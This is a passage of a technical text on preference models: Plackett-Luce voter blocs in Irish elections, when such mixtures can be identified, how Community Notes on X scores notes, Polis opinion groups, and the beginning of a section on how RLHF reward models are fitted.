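For the exit poll, Gormley and Murphy report four blocs. The table gives each candidate's share of first preferences within each bloc.

| Bloc | Size | Banotti | McAleese | Nally | Roche | Scallon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Banotti | 23% | 81% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Mostly McAleese | 27% | 1% | 83% | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| McAleese and Banotti | 36% | 25% | 58% | 4% | 8% | 4% |
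| Scallon and others | 14% | 12% | 9% | 15% | 17% | 47% |

The largest bloc supported candidates from the rival parties Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael. In the bloc that mostly backed McAleese, the next most popular candidate was Rosemary Scallon, the only other conservative. Gormley and Murphy conclude that personality and ideology shaped these blocs more than party did.

They fitted the blocs with EM. Under the table's estimates, a ballot that names only McAleese has a 50% probability of coming from the "mostly McAleese" bloc and a 47% probability of coming from the "McAleese and Banotti" bloc. A second preference for Banotti raises the probability of the "McAleese and Banotti" bloc to about 88%, while a second preference for Scallon raises that of the "mostly McAleese" bloc to about 84%. Even an analyst who knows the blocs well may not be able to tell from a very short ballot which one the voter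 belongs to.

No simple formula gives the best weights in the maximization step, so the researchers use an inner loop. If $r_{ik}$ is the probability that ballot $i$ belongs to bloc $k$, the loop's update for a Plackett-Luce bloc is equivalent to

$$p_{kj} \leftarrow p_{kj}\,\frac{O_{kj}}{E_{kj}}, \qquad O_{kj} = \sum_{i:\, i \text{ ranks } j} r_{ik},$$

where $E_{kj}$ is the number of times the bloc's voters should have picked candidate $j$ under the current weights. To find it, the program goes through every choice on every ballot at which $j$ was still available, and adds up her probability of being picked, weighted by $r_{ik}$. If the bloc's voters picked her 60 times and the weights predicted 50, her weight rises by a fifth before the program rescales the weights to add up to one.

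EM numbers the blocs arbitrarily. Swapping the labels of two blocs leaves every ballot's probability unchanged, so four blocs have 24 equivalent labellings and fifteen have over a trillion. This "label switching" does no harm in a single fit, but it matters when researchers compare several fits or average draws from a Bayesian posterior. If bloc 1 favours Banotti in half the draws and McAleese in the rest, its average mixes two different blocs and represents neither. Sorting the blocs, for example by their support for McAleese, usually solves this, though it can fail when two blocs support her about equally.

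### Fifteen blocs in Dublin West

For the general election, the best-fitting model had 15 blocs. Eight of them are in the table, with Gormley and Murphy's explanations.

| Size | Candidates with the largest weights | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lenihan 0.70, Doherty-Ryan 0.23 | Both represent Fianna Fáil |
| 9% | Lenihan 0.80, Doherty-Ryan 0.19 | Fianna Fáil, then its coalition partner |
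| 9% | Higgins 0.62, Burton 0.17 | Left-wing parties |
| 8% | Higgins 0.37, Lenihan 0.36 | High local profile, possibly geography |
| 7% | Terry 0.59, Burton 0.25 | Fine Gael and Labour, former coalition partners |
| 7% | None above 0.17 | Support spread over most candidates |
| 6% | Higgins 0.52, McDonald 0.42 | The two most left-wing candidates |
| 3% | McDonald 0.72 | Sinn Féin |

Many blocs follow party lines even though the model had no information about parties, which is good evidence that party mattered. The explanations for other blocs are weaker because the researchers came up with them after seeing the results. For instance, support for both Higgins and Lenihan may well be geographical, but the ballots don't show where anyone lives.

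The Dublin West model also allows for voters making their later choices less carefully. It uses a variant of Plackett-Luce that Benter proposed for horse races in 1994, which raises every weight to a power $\alpha_t$ at the $t$-th choice. With $\alpha_t = 1$ this is the ordinary model, and with $\alpha_t = 0$ voters choose at random among the remaining candidates. When Gormley and Murphy treated the electorate as a single bloc, they estimated $\alpha$ at 0.92 for second preferences, 0.66 for third and 0.44 for fourth. With 15 blocs, the estimates rose to 1.00, 0.95 and 0.74. Some of the apparent carelessness in the single-bloc model was therefore disagreement between blocs.

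The estimates fell from 0.94 to 0.41 for sixth preferences and 0.28 for seventh preferences. These two estimates depend on a minority of voters, since the median ballot in Dublin West listed only three candidates.

### How many blocs?

More blocs always fit at least as well, so an analyst needs a reason to stop adding them. Gormley and Murphy used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Its usual form is

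$$\text{BIC} = -2 \log L + q \log M,$$

where $L$ is the maximized likelihood, $q$ the number of parameters and $M$ the number of voters. The model with the lowest value wins. In Dublin West, another bloc adds eight independent weights and one share, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than $9 \times \log(29{,}988)/2 = 46$. Spread over all the ballots, that is an average improvement of only about 0.15% in each ballot's probability. For the exit poll, the required improvement is about 0.8%. A larger sample can therefore justify smaller and more subtle blocs, and the 15 blocs in Dublin West don't mean that its voters were more divided than those in the presidential election.

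The same caution applies to changes during the presidential campaign. The selected models had one bloc in September, two in early October, three on 22 October and four on 23 October. Gormley and Murphy describe an electorate that split up as the campaign went on, which may be broadly true. But different companies ran the last two polls, a day apart, so sampling differences could easily explain the extra bloc. Three of the models also included a "noise" bloc that ranks candidates at random. This bloc accounted for 40% of respondents on 2 October.

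The researchers also tried cross-validation, which fits the blocs to some ballots and checks how well they predict others. It always favoured the largest number of blocs they had fitted, and they dismissed this as overfitting. But cross-validation is meant to penalize overfitting, so preferences may instead vary too continuously for any small number of blocs to capture. If so, the number of blocs is partly a choice about how much detail to report.

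A Bayesian analyst can treat the number of blocs as unknown. In a mixture of finite mixtures, the number $K$ has its own prior, and each value of $K$ has a prior for the blocs' shares and weights. The posterior might then give a 55% probability to four blocs and 30% to five, which is more informative than reporting four. But these probabilities assume that voters within a bloc follow the Plackett-Luce model. If they don't, the posterior from a large sample will favour extra blocs to make up for the misfit, as BIC does.

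Voters in other elections also seem to fall into several blocs. In approval voting, each voter approves as many options as she likes. Gormley and Murphy suggest modeling these votes as a mixture of blocs, each with its own approval probability for each option. In 2025, Piotr Faliszewski and colleagues fitted such mixtures to residents' approval votes on local spending projects and found that one bloc was rarely enough.

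### Different blocs, identical ballots

Even if the number of blocs is right, several sets of blocs may fit the votes equally well. As noted earlier, a population split equally between the rankings ABCD and BADC makes the same single choices as one split equally between ABDC and BACD. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair to show that rankings of any two or three of the options can't distinguish the populations either. If people rank only A, C and D, for example, both populations split evenly between ACD and ADC. Only rankings of all four options distinguish them. An Irish-style ballot that stops after two names would not be enough, because both populations would produce equal numbers of AB and BA ballots.

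Complete rankings can fail too. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved that a mixture of $k$ Plackett-Luce types over $m$ options is not identifiable when

$$m \le 2k - 1,$$

even if everyone ranks every option and label switching doesn't count as a difference. Two types therefore need at least four options, and three types need at least six.

For example, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and B and C have equal weights in every type. The two electorates below contain different types but produce the same ballots.

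| | Types | A first | A second | A third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electorate 1 | 20% give A weight 0.2, 80% give A weight 0.6 | 52% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| Electorate 2 | 70% give A weight 0.4, 30% give A weight 0.8 | 52% | 29.3% | 18.7% |

Since voters are indifferent between B and C, only A's place on a ballot is informative. With $m$ options, the ballots give $m-1$ independent frequencies. But $k$ types of voter have $k$ weights for A and $k-1$ independent shares. These $2k-1$ unknowns are too many to determine from the frequencies whenever $m \le 2k-1$. Zhao and colleagues build their proof from electorates like these.

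They also proved that two types are always identifiable with four or more options. For larger numbers of types, they have a weaker result, called generic identifiability. This means that the ambiguous cases make up a set of measure zero, so someone who drew the weights and shares at random from a continuous distribution would have no chance of hitting one. A mixture of $k$ types is generically identifiable if

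$$m \ge 6 \quad \text{and} \quad k \le \left\lfloor \frac{m-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

The exclamation mark is a factorial, so the limit grows quickly.

| Options | Not strictly identifiable with | Proved generically identifiable with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 3 or more types | 2 types (also strictly) |
| 6 or 7 | 4 or more types | up to 2 types |
| 8 or 9 | 5 or more types | up to 6 types |
| 10 | 6 or more types | up to 24 types |

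The proof of the generic result treats one ranking as several answers from the same person. With eight options, it splits the options into groups of three, three and two. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a voter's rankings within separate groups are independent once her type is known. Each ballot therefore gives three independent pieces of evidence about her type, and an earlier theorem shows that three are usually enough to determine the types. As with the canteen customers who chose repeatedly, the argument depends on this independence.

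Zhao and colleagues point out that neither positive result covers the four Irish blocs over five candidates. Other blocs of different sizes might therefore fit the exit poll just as well. Their theorem doesn't prove that such blocs exist for these data, since the known ambiguous cases need all candidates but one to have equal weights, and the estimated blocs are far from that. Small standard errors can't rule out other blocs, because they describe the likelihood only near one solution. The guarantees also don't cover the Dublin West model, which has 15 types and nine candidates. Because Plackett-Luce is a special case of Benter's model, the strict result also applies to Benter's model.

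Generic identifiability can hold even when each person provides little information. In 2022, Xiaomin Zhang and colleagues proved it for mixtures of two Bradley-Terry types, using only pairwise comparisons. The ABCD example is consistent with their result because voters of the same type always answer the same way in it, which puts it at the extreme edge of what the model allows. But real types may be close to such cases, and an analyst would then need a very large sample to distinguish them.

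### What voters' characteristics add

Knowing something about the voters can also resolve an ambiguity. Gormley and Murphy, in *Clustering ranked preference data using sociodemographic covariates*, extended their model to include characteristics such as age, using a "mixture of experts". In one version, the characteristics $w_i$ affect only which bloc a voter is likely to belong to:

$$\log \frac{\pi_k(w_i)}{\pi_1(w_i)} = \beta_k^\top w_i,$$

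where $\pi_k(w_i)$ is the probability of belonging to bloc $k$. In another version, they affect the candidates' weights within a bloc. The characteristics can also affect both or neither, and the researchers compare all four versions with BIC. They found the approach useful for both a food survey and Irish election data.

The version in which voters' characteristics affect only their bloc membership can make short ballots more informative. Suppose older voters are three times as likely to be in the "mostly McAleese" bloc as in the one that also likes Banotti. If an older voter names only McAleese, and we consider just these two blocs, the probability that the voter is in the first is now about 81%.

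Separating the ballots by age can also distinguish the two electorates in the three-candidate example, which the total ballots could not do. Suppose half the voters in Electorate 1 are young, and the type that gives A weight 0.2 makes up 10% of young voters and 30% of older ones. Young voters then put A first 56% of the time and second 29.7% of the time. The types in Electorate 2 could also give A 56% of young voters' first preferences, but A would then come second only 27.7% of the time.

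This works only if a type's preferences are the same at every age, which is the assumption Goodman made about groups in different precincts. If young and old members of a type rank the candidates differently, that difference may wrongly appear in the estimates as a difference in membership. Letting age affect the weights as well avoids this assumption but loses much of the extra information.

### Partial ballots that are enough for two types

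Few voters rank everyone, so the results for complete rankings are of limited use in real elections. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, asked which shorter answers are enough. For two types and at least four options, any one of these kinds of data identifies the mixture:

- each person's top three, in order
- some people's top two, in order, and comparisons of every pair by others
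- single choices from every set of two, three and four options
- rankings of every set of four options

Single choices are enough because comparing choices from menus of different sizes reveals parts of a ranking. Suppose 40% of people choose B from B, C and D, but only 25% choose it when A is also available. The 15% who switch must be the people who rank A first and B second. Zhao and Xia use this to recover everyone's top two from choices, then combine them with the pairwise comparisons.

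They also show that if voters rank at most their top $\ell$ candidates, a mixture of $k$ types isn't strictly identifiable when $\ell \le 2k-2$, however many candidates there are. Ballots with at most four names therefore can't guarantee the recovery of three types. In Dublin West, where half the voters listed three names or fewer, any evidence that distinguishes 15 blocs must come largely from the longer ballots, whose later preferences appear to be the most random.

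All these results assume that the kind of answer a person gives is unrelated to her preferences. This is reasonable if a researcher assigns questions at random. It is much less reasonable if supporters of one party stop ranking early, and in that case even top-three ballots might lead us to infer the wrong types.

### Making rankings longer with machine-written answers

People who rank an AI assistant's answers may also belong to types, but they usually see only two to four answers at a time. Li and colleagues tried to overcome this limit by lengthening the rankings. Their method, MoPLEx, has a language model write extra answers to each question and places them, unordered, below all the answers that people ranked. It then uses EM to fit a mixture of Plackett-Luce models, with a separately tuned language model scoring the answers for each type. The likelihood has the same form as for an Irish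 ballot that stops early, although people never had the chance to rank the extra answers.

MoPLEx scores only a few answers exactly and estimates the others from how the scores change with the text's numerical representation. This cut computing time to as little as half and memory use to a third, with similar accuracy.

The researchers tested it on two datasets. UltraFeedback has four answers per question, ranked separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The researchers treated each criterion as a type. Persona has pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles. The table shows how often each method assigned a ranking to the right type and how often it put two answers in the right order.

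| | UltraFeedback | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Right type, guessing | 25% | 8% |
| Right type, best earlier mixture | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Right type, MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% |
| Right order, best earlier method | 63.3% | 57.7% |
| Right order, MoPLEx | 75.0% | 76.4% |

The added answers account for only part of these large gains. Without those answers, the method still put 70.7% of UltraFeedback pairs in the right order. The 4.3-point difference is an average over three training runs, and results typically varied by almost three points between runs. Li and colleagues don't report how often the version without added answers found the right type, so their results don't show how much the longer rankings helped to find it.

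They also offer a proof that longer rankings make the mixture identifiable if there are at least as many added machine-written answers as types and the added answers all have different scores. But the proof assumes that people could rank any answer near the top, and it relies on how often an added answer comes first or second. That never happens in MoPLEx's data, because the method always puts the added answers last.

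Lengthening the rankings by a fixed rule can't reveal differences between people that were missing from the short rankings. Two populations that give the same short rankings and receive the same added answers end up with the same lengthened rankings. Maximizing the likelihood doesn't distinguish them either, because the likelihood is highest when the added answers' weights are close to zero, and the formula then becomes the one for the short rankings and has the same ambiguities.

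In practice, the scores can't move this freely, because one language model per type has to score the answers to every question. Patterns in the text across thousands of rankings probably help separate the types, and the added answers may help by showing the models more examples of poor writing. These benefits depend on the added answers being worse than the existing ones. When Li and colleagues checked this with scoring models trained on UltraFeedback, over 81% of the added answers scored below the existing ones, and none reached the top two.

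That leaves nearly a fifth that may be in the wrong place. The method also places machine-written answers last for everyone, which erases any difference in how much different types of people like them. Asking people to rank some of the added answers would test the assumption and provide the information the proof requires.

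## Ratings of fact-checking notes on X

In Community Notes, a system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to other people's posts. Other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and an algorithm uses these ratings to determine whether everyone sees the note. According to X, a note appears once enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. The algorithm infers from the ratings alone which raters usually disagree with each other. It gives each rater a position on a line, whereas Gormley and Murphy sorted Irish voters into a few blocs.

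Almost all possible ratings are missing. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analyzes 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million people gave to 2.33 million notes. That is fewer than one rating for every 10,000 possible pairs of rater and note, even though the researchers had already dropped the least active raters and the least rated notes. Raters also choose which notes to rate, so ratings may be missing not at random, like the song ratings.

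### How the algorithm scores a note

The core of the algorithm is biased matrix factorization, a method from recommender systems. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on Community Notes, describe it in *Gaming Consensus*. It codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a global mean and $i_u$ is the rater's intercept, which is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the rater's and the note's positions on the line. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero, so the model predicts higher ratings for notes from the rater's own side. The note's intercept $i_n$ is the support that remains after accounting for the other terms, and a note typically needs an intercept above 0.40 to appear.

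Let $e_{un}$ be the difference between the actual rating and the predicted one. The algorithm chooses all these numbers to minimize

$$\sum_{(u,n)} \Big[e_{un}^2 + \lambda_f\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2) + \lambda_i\,(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_n^2)\Big],$$

where the sum runs over the recorded ratings. The penalties, known as regularization, pull every estimate towards zero, much as partial pooling pulled small groups in a poll towards a shared mean. The weights are $\lambda_i = 0.15$ and $\lambda_f = 0.03$, according to Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*. Because large intercepts cost five times as much as large factors, the algorithm attributes support to shared viewpoints where it can.

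Suppose two camps of raters have positions 0.5 and −0.5, based on their ratings of other notes, and $\mu + i_u = 0.4$ for every rater. The table shows the intercepts that minimize the loss for four notes.

| Who rates the note | Rated helpful | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Both camps equally, and everyone finds it helpful | 100% | 0.52 |
| Both camps equally, and 90% of each find it helpful | 90% | 0.43 |
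| Only one camp, and everyone finds it helpful | 100% | 0.25 |
| 90% from one camp, who all find it helpful, and 10% from the other, who don't | 90% | 0.15 |

Only the first two notes pass the threshold. The third may be just as good as the first, but all its raters come from one camp, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they like the note because it is helpful or because it suits their side. The penalties make the algorithm favour the second explanation. The fourth note has only a few dissenters, but they are enough to make its support look partisan.

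All four notes would have appeared under the rule that X used until 28 February 2022, which required at least 84% of a note's raters to find it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after X replaced this rule. Raters' estimated positions became less divided into two camps, even among people who were active in both periods. However, the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but with only 160 notes the difference could be due to chance.

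The comparison is observational, the pool of contributors was growing at the time, and a banner told raters about the new rule. New contributors earn the right to write notes partly by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus, so some ratings may reflect what raters expect others to think rather than their own opinion.

### What X has added since

X still gives each rater and each note a single factor "to avoid overfitting", according to documentation quoted by Andreou and Sirivianos, though it expects to add more factors as the data grow. It has supplemented the core model with separate models for particular topics and groups, minimum numbers of helpful ratings, and filters on raters. A note's factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The third and fourth notes in the example would also fail this requirement.

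In May 2025 X extended its checks for coordination between note writers and raters. When the algorithm detects unusual correlations, it stops the ratings involved from helping a note to appear (BetaNews, *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system*, 2025). After criticism that notes appeared too slowly, X announced a pilot of a new way to aggregate ratings in November 2025, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

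Most notes never get a verdict. In January 2025, 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had the status "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful" and 88.1% were "needs more ratings". R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that this last status covers some notes that few people have reviewed and others that are blocked for a reason other than too few ratings.

### Two sets of notes behind the same ratings

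The note intercept is supposed to measure quality regardless of viewpoint. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, show that ratings alone can't determine it, even if the model is exactly right and there is no noise. In a simplified version, rater $i$ has position $u_i$, note $j$ has quality $q_j$ and leaning $v_j$, and the rating is

$$r_{ij} = q_j + u_i v_j.$$

Now move every rater by the same amount $\gamma$ and adjust each note's quality to compensate:

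$$(q_j + \gamma v_j) + (u_i - \gamma)\,v_j = q_j + u_i v_j.$$

Every rating stays the same. In the example, note A has quality 0.8 and leans left ($v = -1$), and note B has quality 0.6 and leans right ($v = 1$). Three people rate both notes on a continuous scale.

| Rater's position | Rating of A | Rating of B | Position after a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1 |
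| 2 | −1.2 | 2.6 | 1 |

After the shift, A's quality is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$ and B's is $0.6 + 1 = 1.6$, so B now looks much better. The first rater's score for A is still $-0.2 + 1.5 = 1.3$, and the other five ratings are unchanged too.

In this model, a note's quality is the rating it would get from someone at zero, so moving the zero point changes whose judgment counts as neutral. Before the shift, the neutral person was the second rater. Afterwards, it is an imaginary person halfway between the second and third. Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score was harmless because it kept the options in the same order, but this shift can change the order of the notes because it adds more to the quality of right-leaning notes than to that of left-leaning ones.

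In the example, any shift greater than 0.1 puts B ahead. In general, the shift needed to reverse two notes is the difference in their quality divided by the difference in their leaning. Notes with the same leaning keep their order, and only a large shift can reverse two notes with similar leanings and very different quality. But for any two notes with different leanings, some shift reverses their order, so no method that uses only ratings can guarantee the right order. The full model has other ambiguities, such as the scale of the line and which end is positive, but Gamba and colleagues prove that only the choice of zero affects how the notes rank by quality.

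### How regularization chooses the zero point

The algorithm still returns a single answer, because the penalties differ between solutions that fit the ratings equally well. The penalty on raters' positions is smallest when the average rater is at zero. The penalty on quality pulls the other way under the conditions described below, because shifting the zero point away from its true place makes the quality estimates larger. The compromise is a shift of

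$$\gamma^* = \frac{\mu_u}{1 + \kappa \rho\, \sigma_v^2 / \tau^2},$$

where $\mu_u$ is the average rater's true position, $\kappa$ is the penalty weight on quality divided by the weight on raters' positions, $\rho$ is the number of notes per rater, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the mean squared leaning of the notes. The fit also determines $\tau$, the scale of the line. Since the denominator is greater than one, the zero point always moves part of the way towards the average rater.

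This result requires that the notes' leanings average zero, that quality is unrelated to leaning, and that the penalties are very light overall. Under those conditions, the algorithm is guaranteed to recover the true order of any set of notes only if the pool of raters is balanced, meaning $\mu_u = 0$. With an unbalanced pool, it can still recover the order when the differences in quality are large enough.

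The penalty weights determine how far the zero point moves. In the researchers' simulations with equal weights, the shift was about half of $\mu_u$ when the pool was close to balanced. With Community Notes' ratio of five to one and everything else unchanged, the formula gives a shift of about a sixth of $\mu_u$. Suppose A and B belonged to a large collection of notes that met the conditions, and the average rater stood at 0.5. A shift of half that amount would wrongly put B ahead of A, 0.85 to 0.55, while a shift of a sixth would keep A ahead, 0.72 to 0.68.

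A heavier penalty on quality only partly solves the problem, because it pulls all the quality estimates towards zero and can make them uninformative. It also favours estimates in which quality is unrelated to leaning, so if one side's notes really are better on average, the algorithm will understate the difference even when the pool is balanced. Increasing the penalty makes this error worse.

At the other extreme, a very light penalty on quality puts the zero point at the average rater, so the algorithm ranks notes by their average rating. That would be reasonable if X wanted to please as many raters as possible and the raters were typical of its users. Gamba and colleagues therefore regard choosing the penalty weights as deciding whose perspective defines quality.

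### What the simulations tested

The researchers simulated 101 raters and 100 notes, and varied the average rater's position from −2 to 2. The algorithm's zero point shifted about as much as the formula predicted. With the average rater at 2, the predicted shift was 0.80, and two measures of it gave 0.72 and 0.78. The ten notes the algorithm ranked highest were close to the best available when the pool of raters was balanced, but were worse the further the average rater was from zero in either direction. With only "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings, the predicted shift was 0.79, and one measure gave 0.77 but the other gave only 0.57.

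They also generated ratings in three ways that don't fit the model. The zero point moved with the average rater in all three, but in two of them, even a balanced pool of raters wasn't enough for the algorithm to recover quality. In one of those two, people prefer notes close to their own position, as voters with ideal points do.

All these data were synthetic, and the simulations covered only the core algorithm, without X's filters, display rules or missing ratings. The formula for the zero point applies only to a single dimension. A filter that removes some raters would change the average position and therefore the zero point. X's limit on a note's factor, $v$, should reduce the resulting error, because a shift of $\gamma$ changes the note's quality by $\gamma v$, which is small for notes near the centre. Nobody can calculate the actual error from the ratings, because the ratings don't identify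 the average rater's true position.

### Information that could fix the zero point

Gamba and colleagues suggest three possible repairs. One is to have experts judge the quality of some notes, which would set the zero point at the experts' perspective. Neutrality would then depend on the choice of experts instead of the raters, but that choice would at least be visible.

X could instead require high ratings from both sides of the spectrum. Only good notes with little leaning would pass, and their scores depend least on the zero point. The rule would reject good notes that lean strongly, and someone would still have to decide where to divide the two sides. In the example, neither A nor B would pass, because the rater at 2 dislikes A and the rater at −0.5 gives B only 0.1.

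Features of the notes, such as whether they cite sources, could also provide evidence of quality. Shifting the raters' positions doesn't change whether a note has a source. But it is hard to find features that indicate quality and that writers can't easily add to poor notes.

Separate measures of ideology would help too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings with ideological scales for 13 countries. The algorithm's factor aligned with the left-right axis, which supports the usual interpretation of raters' positions. Researchers could use such scales to set the zero point at, say, a country's average voter, though choosing that voter would again be a decision about whose view is neutral. They also found that the algorithm's search for agreement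 leaves polarizing content with too little moderation.

### A second dimension of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one dimension is enough to describe how raters disagree. They hid 2% of the ratings, fitted the model to the rest with different numbers of dimensions, and predicted the hidden ratings. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) on the scale from 0 to 1.

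| Dimensions | Error on hidden ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

Adding a second dimension clearly improved the predictions, but adding a third hardly did. Comparing predictions was a better test than measuring how much of the variation each dimension accounts for. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, a two-dimensional model still divided the variation equally between its dimensions, but it predicted hidden ratings no better than a model with no dimensions.

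They interpret the first dimension as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, because notes about Covid-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on the second. To check whether the second dimension reflected more than those two topics, they estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of Covid and Ukraine notes. Adding the second dimension reduced the error by a further 0.064 for Covid and 0.070 for Ukraine, so raters' disagreements on other topics help predict how they rate notes on these two. The interpretation as trust in institutions is less certain, because the second dimension in this test was only weakly correlated with the one they had linked to trust, and about equally with the left-right dimension.

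The researchers then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those closest to the centre of the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. The furthest notes had low intercepts in the one-dimensional and two-dimensional models, so the present rule would reject them with either model. Some may be less helpful, so the gap doesn't show that X was wrong to withhold them.

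A second dimension would let X see who supports such notes, but X would have to decide how to use that information. Requiring agreement across both divides would be stricter than the present rule, and requiring it across either would be more lenient. The algorithm would also need a zero point on each dimension, because Gamba and colleagues show that positions on each can be shifted independently without changing the ratings.

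A simpler problem for smaller language communities is a lack of raters. X had published 7.8% of the notes written in Greek script, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The typical Greek note had 19 ratings, while the typical note overall had 37. When Andreou and Sirivianos reweighted the Greek notes to match the overall distribution of ratings per note, much as pollsters reweight groups of respondents, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.7%. This may overcorrect, because publication itself attracts ratings.

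### Notes that appear and then disappear

The algorithm updates its scores as new ratings arrive. Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes up to July 2024. Of these, 43,782 appeared publicly at some point, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. Notes on posts about health or politics, and on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear.

The number of ratings rose sharply once a note became visible. Raters whose past ratings resembled the note writer's gave more support, while those who usually disagreed with the writer gave more negative ratings. Counterfactual estimates suggest that the raters who usually disagreed contributed substantially to notes disappearing.

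Early and later ratings of a note therefore come from different mixtures of people, or from people who behave differently once the note is public. A model that treats all the ratings as evidence about one fixed level of helpfulness pools the two periods completely. The change in status doesn't show which verdict was better, because later raters may have noticed real mistakes or may have been defending their side.

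Coordinated accounts can also violate the assumption that ratings express independent opinions. Selvam and colleagues found that such accounts could sometimes make a lower-quality note appear to have support from both camps, and X has since introduced countermeasures.

### Polis: describing the groups

Polis, an open-source program for public consultations, also looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's, but can't reply to them. Where Community Notes uses raters' positions to adjust the score of each note, Polis shows participants which opinion groups they form and what each group thinks. A 2021 paper by Christopher Small and colleagues describes the method, which has four main steps:

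1. The program builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, coding agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills each missing vote with the average of the votes that the statement did receive.
2. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which participants' votes vary most, and gives each participant a position on a two-dimensional map.
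3. The program moves people who cast few votes away from the centre. If someone voted on $n$ of $S$ statements, it multiplies both coordinates by $\sqrt{S/n}$.
4. A clustering algorithm called k-means groups people who are close together. It assigns each person to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves every centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. The program tries between two and five groups and keeps the number that separates them best.

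The third step is necessary because the first fills in each missing vote with the statement's average. Principal component analysis measures votes from that average, so a filled-in vote adds nothing to a person's position. If someone votes on 9 of 100 statements, chosen at random, her position will on average be only 9% as far from the centre as if she had voted on all of them. Multiplying by $\sqrt{100/9} = 3.3$ raises this to 30%, so she still looks more moderate on the map than she is. This resembles partial pooling, since people who vote on fewer statements stay closer to the average.

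Filling the gaps also assumes that people who haven't voted on a statement resemble those who have. That assumption is more reasonable when the program chooses which statements people see than when participants stop voting because the statements annoy them. Votes are then missing not at random, and correcting for the number of votes doesn't remove the bias.

To find common ground, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies these shares together. Suppose 900 participants belong to one group and 100 to another. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller has 82% support overall, but scores only $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. A statement supported by 70% of each group scores 0.49. Once the groups are fixed, the calculation doesn't need a neutral point between them, and the larger group can't give a statement a high score through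 its size alone. But the scores depend on where the program draws the boundaries between groups, and a different number of groups can change which statements score highest.

In 2015 vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation project, used Polis to discuss how to regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. Participants at first divided into supporters and opponents of Uber. Over time they proposed statements that drew support from both groups, on matters such as passenger safety and insurance, and the government used the results when it wrote new rules. Because the participants were volunteers, the sizes of the groups don't show how many people in Taiwan held each view.

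## Anonymous comparisons used to train AI assistants

Community Notes and Polis track which ratings come from the same person. The usual method for training AI assistants on people's preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), doesn't use this information. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the developer pools all their choices to fit one set of scores.

Liu and colleagues describe three stages. The developer first trains a language model to imitate answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare answers to the same question. For example, when someone asked who the South African president was, one model named Jacob Zuma and another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model $r(x, y)$, which scores answer $y$ to question $x$. It is usually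 a language model whose last layer now produces a single number. If $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the other, the fitting procedure minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_i^+) - r(x_i, y_i^-)\big).$$

In the last stage, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the assistant close to the model from the first stage. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that earlier model and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty, the best possible assistant gives answer $y$ with probability

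$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but uses the same Bradley-Terry formula. Both methods assume that all annotators share one set of scores and that their choices differ only by chance.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what the scores mean when that assumption is false. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the instructions she followed, the day of the week or her momentary mistakes.

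Suppose annotators compare $m$ options in uniformly random pairs, the data are unlimited, and each option can have any score. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of comparisons that $a$ wins against $b$, with $p(a,a) = 1/2$. The Borda count of an option is its average share against all the options:

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{b} p(a,b).$$

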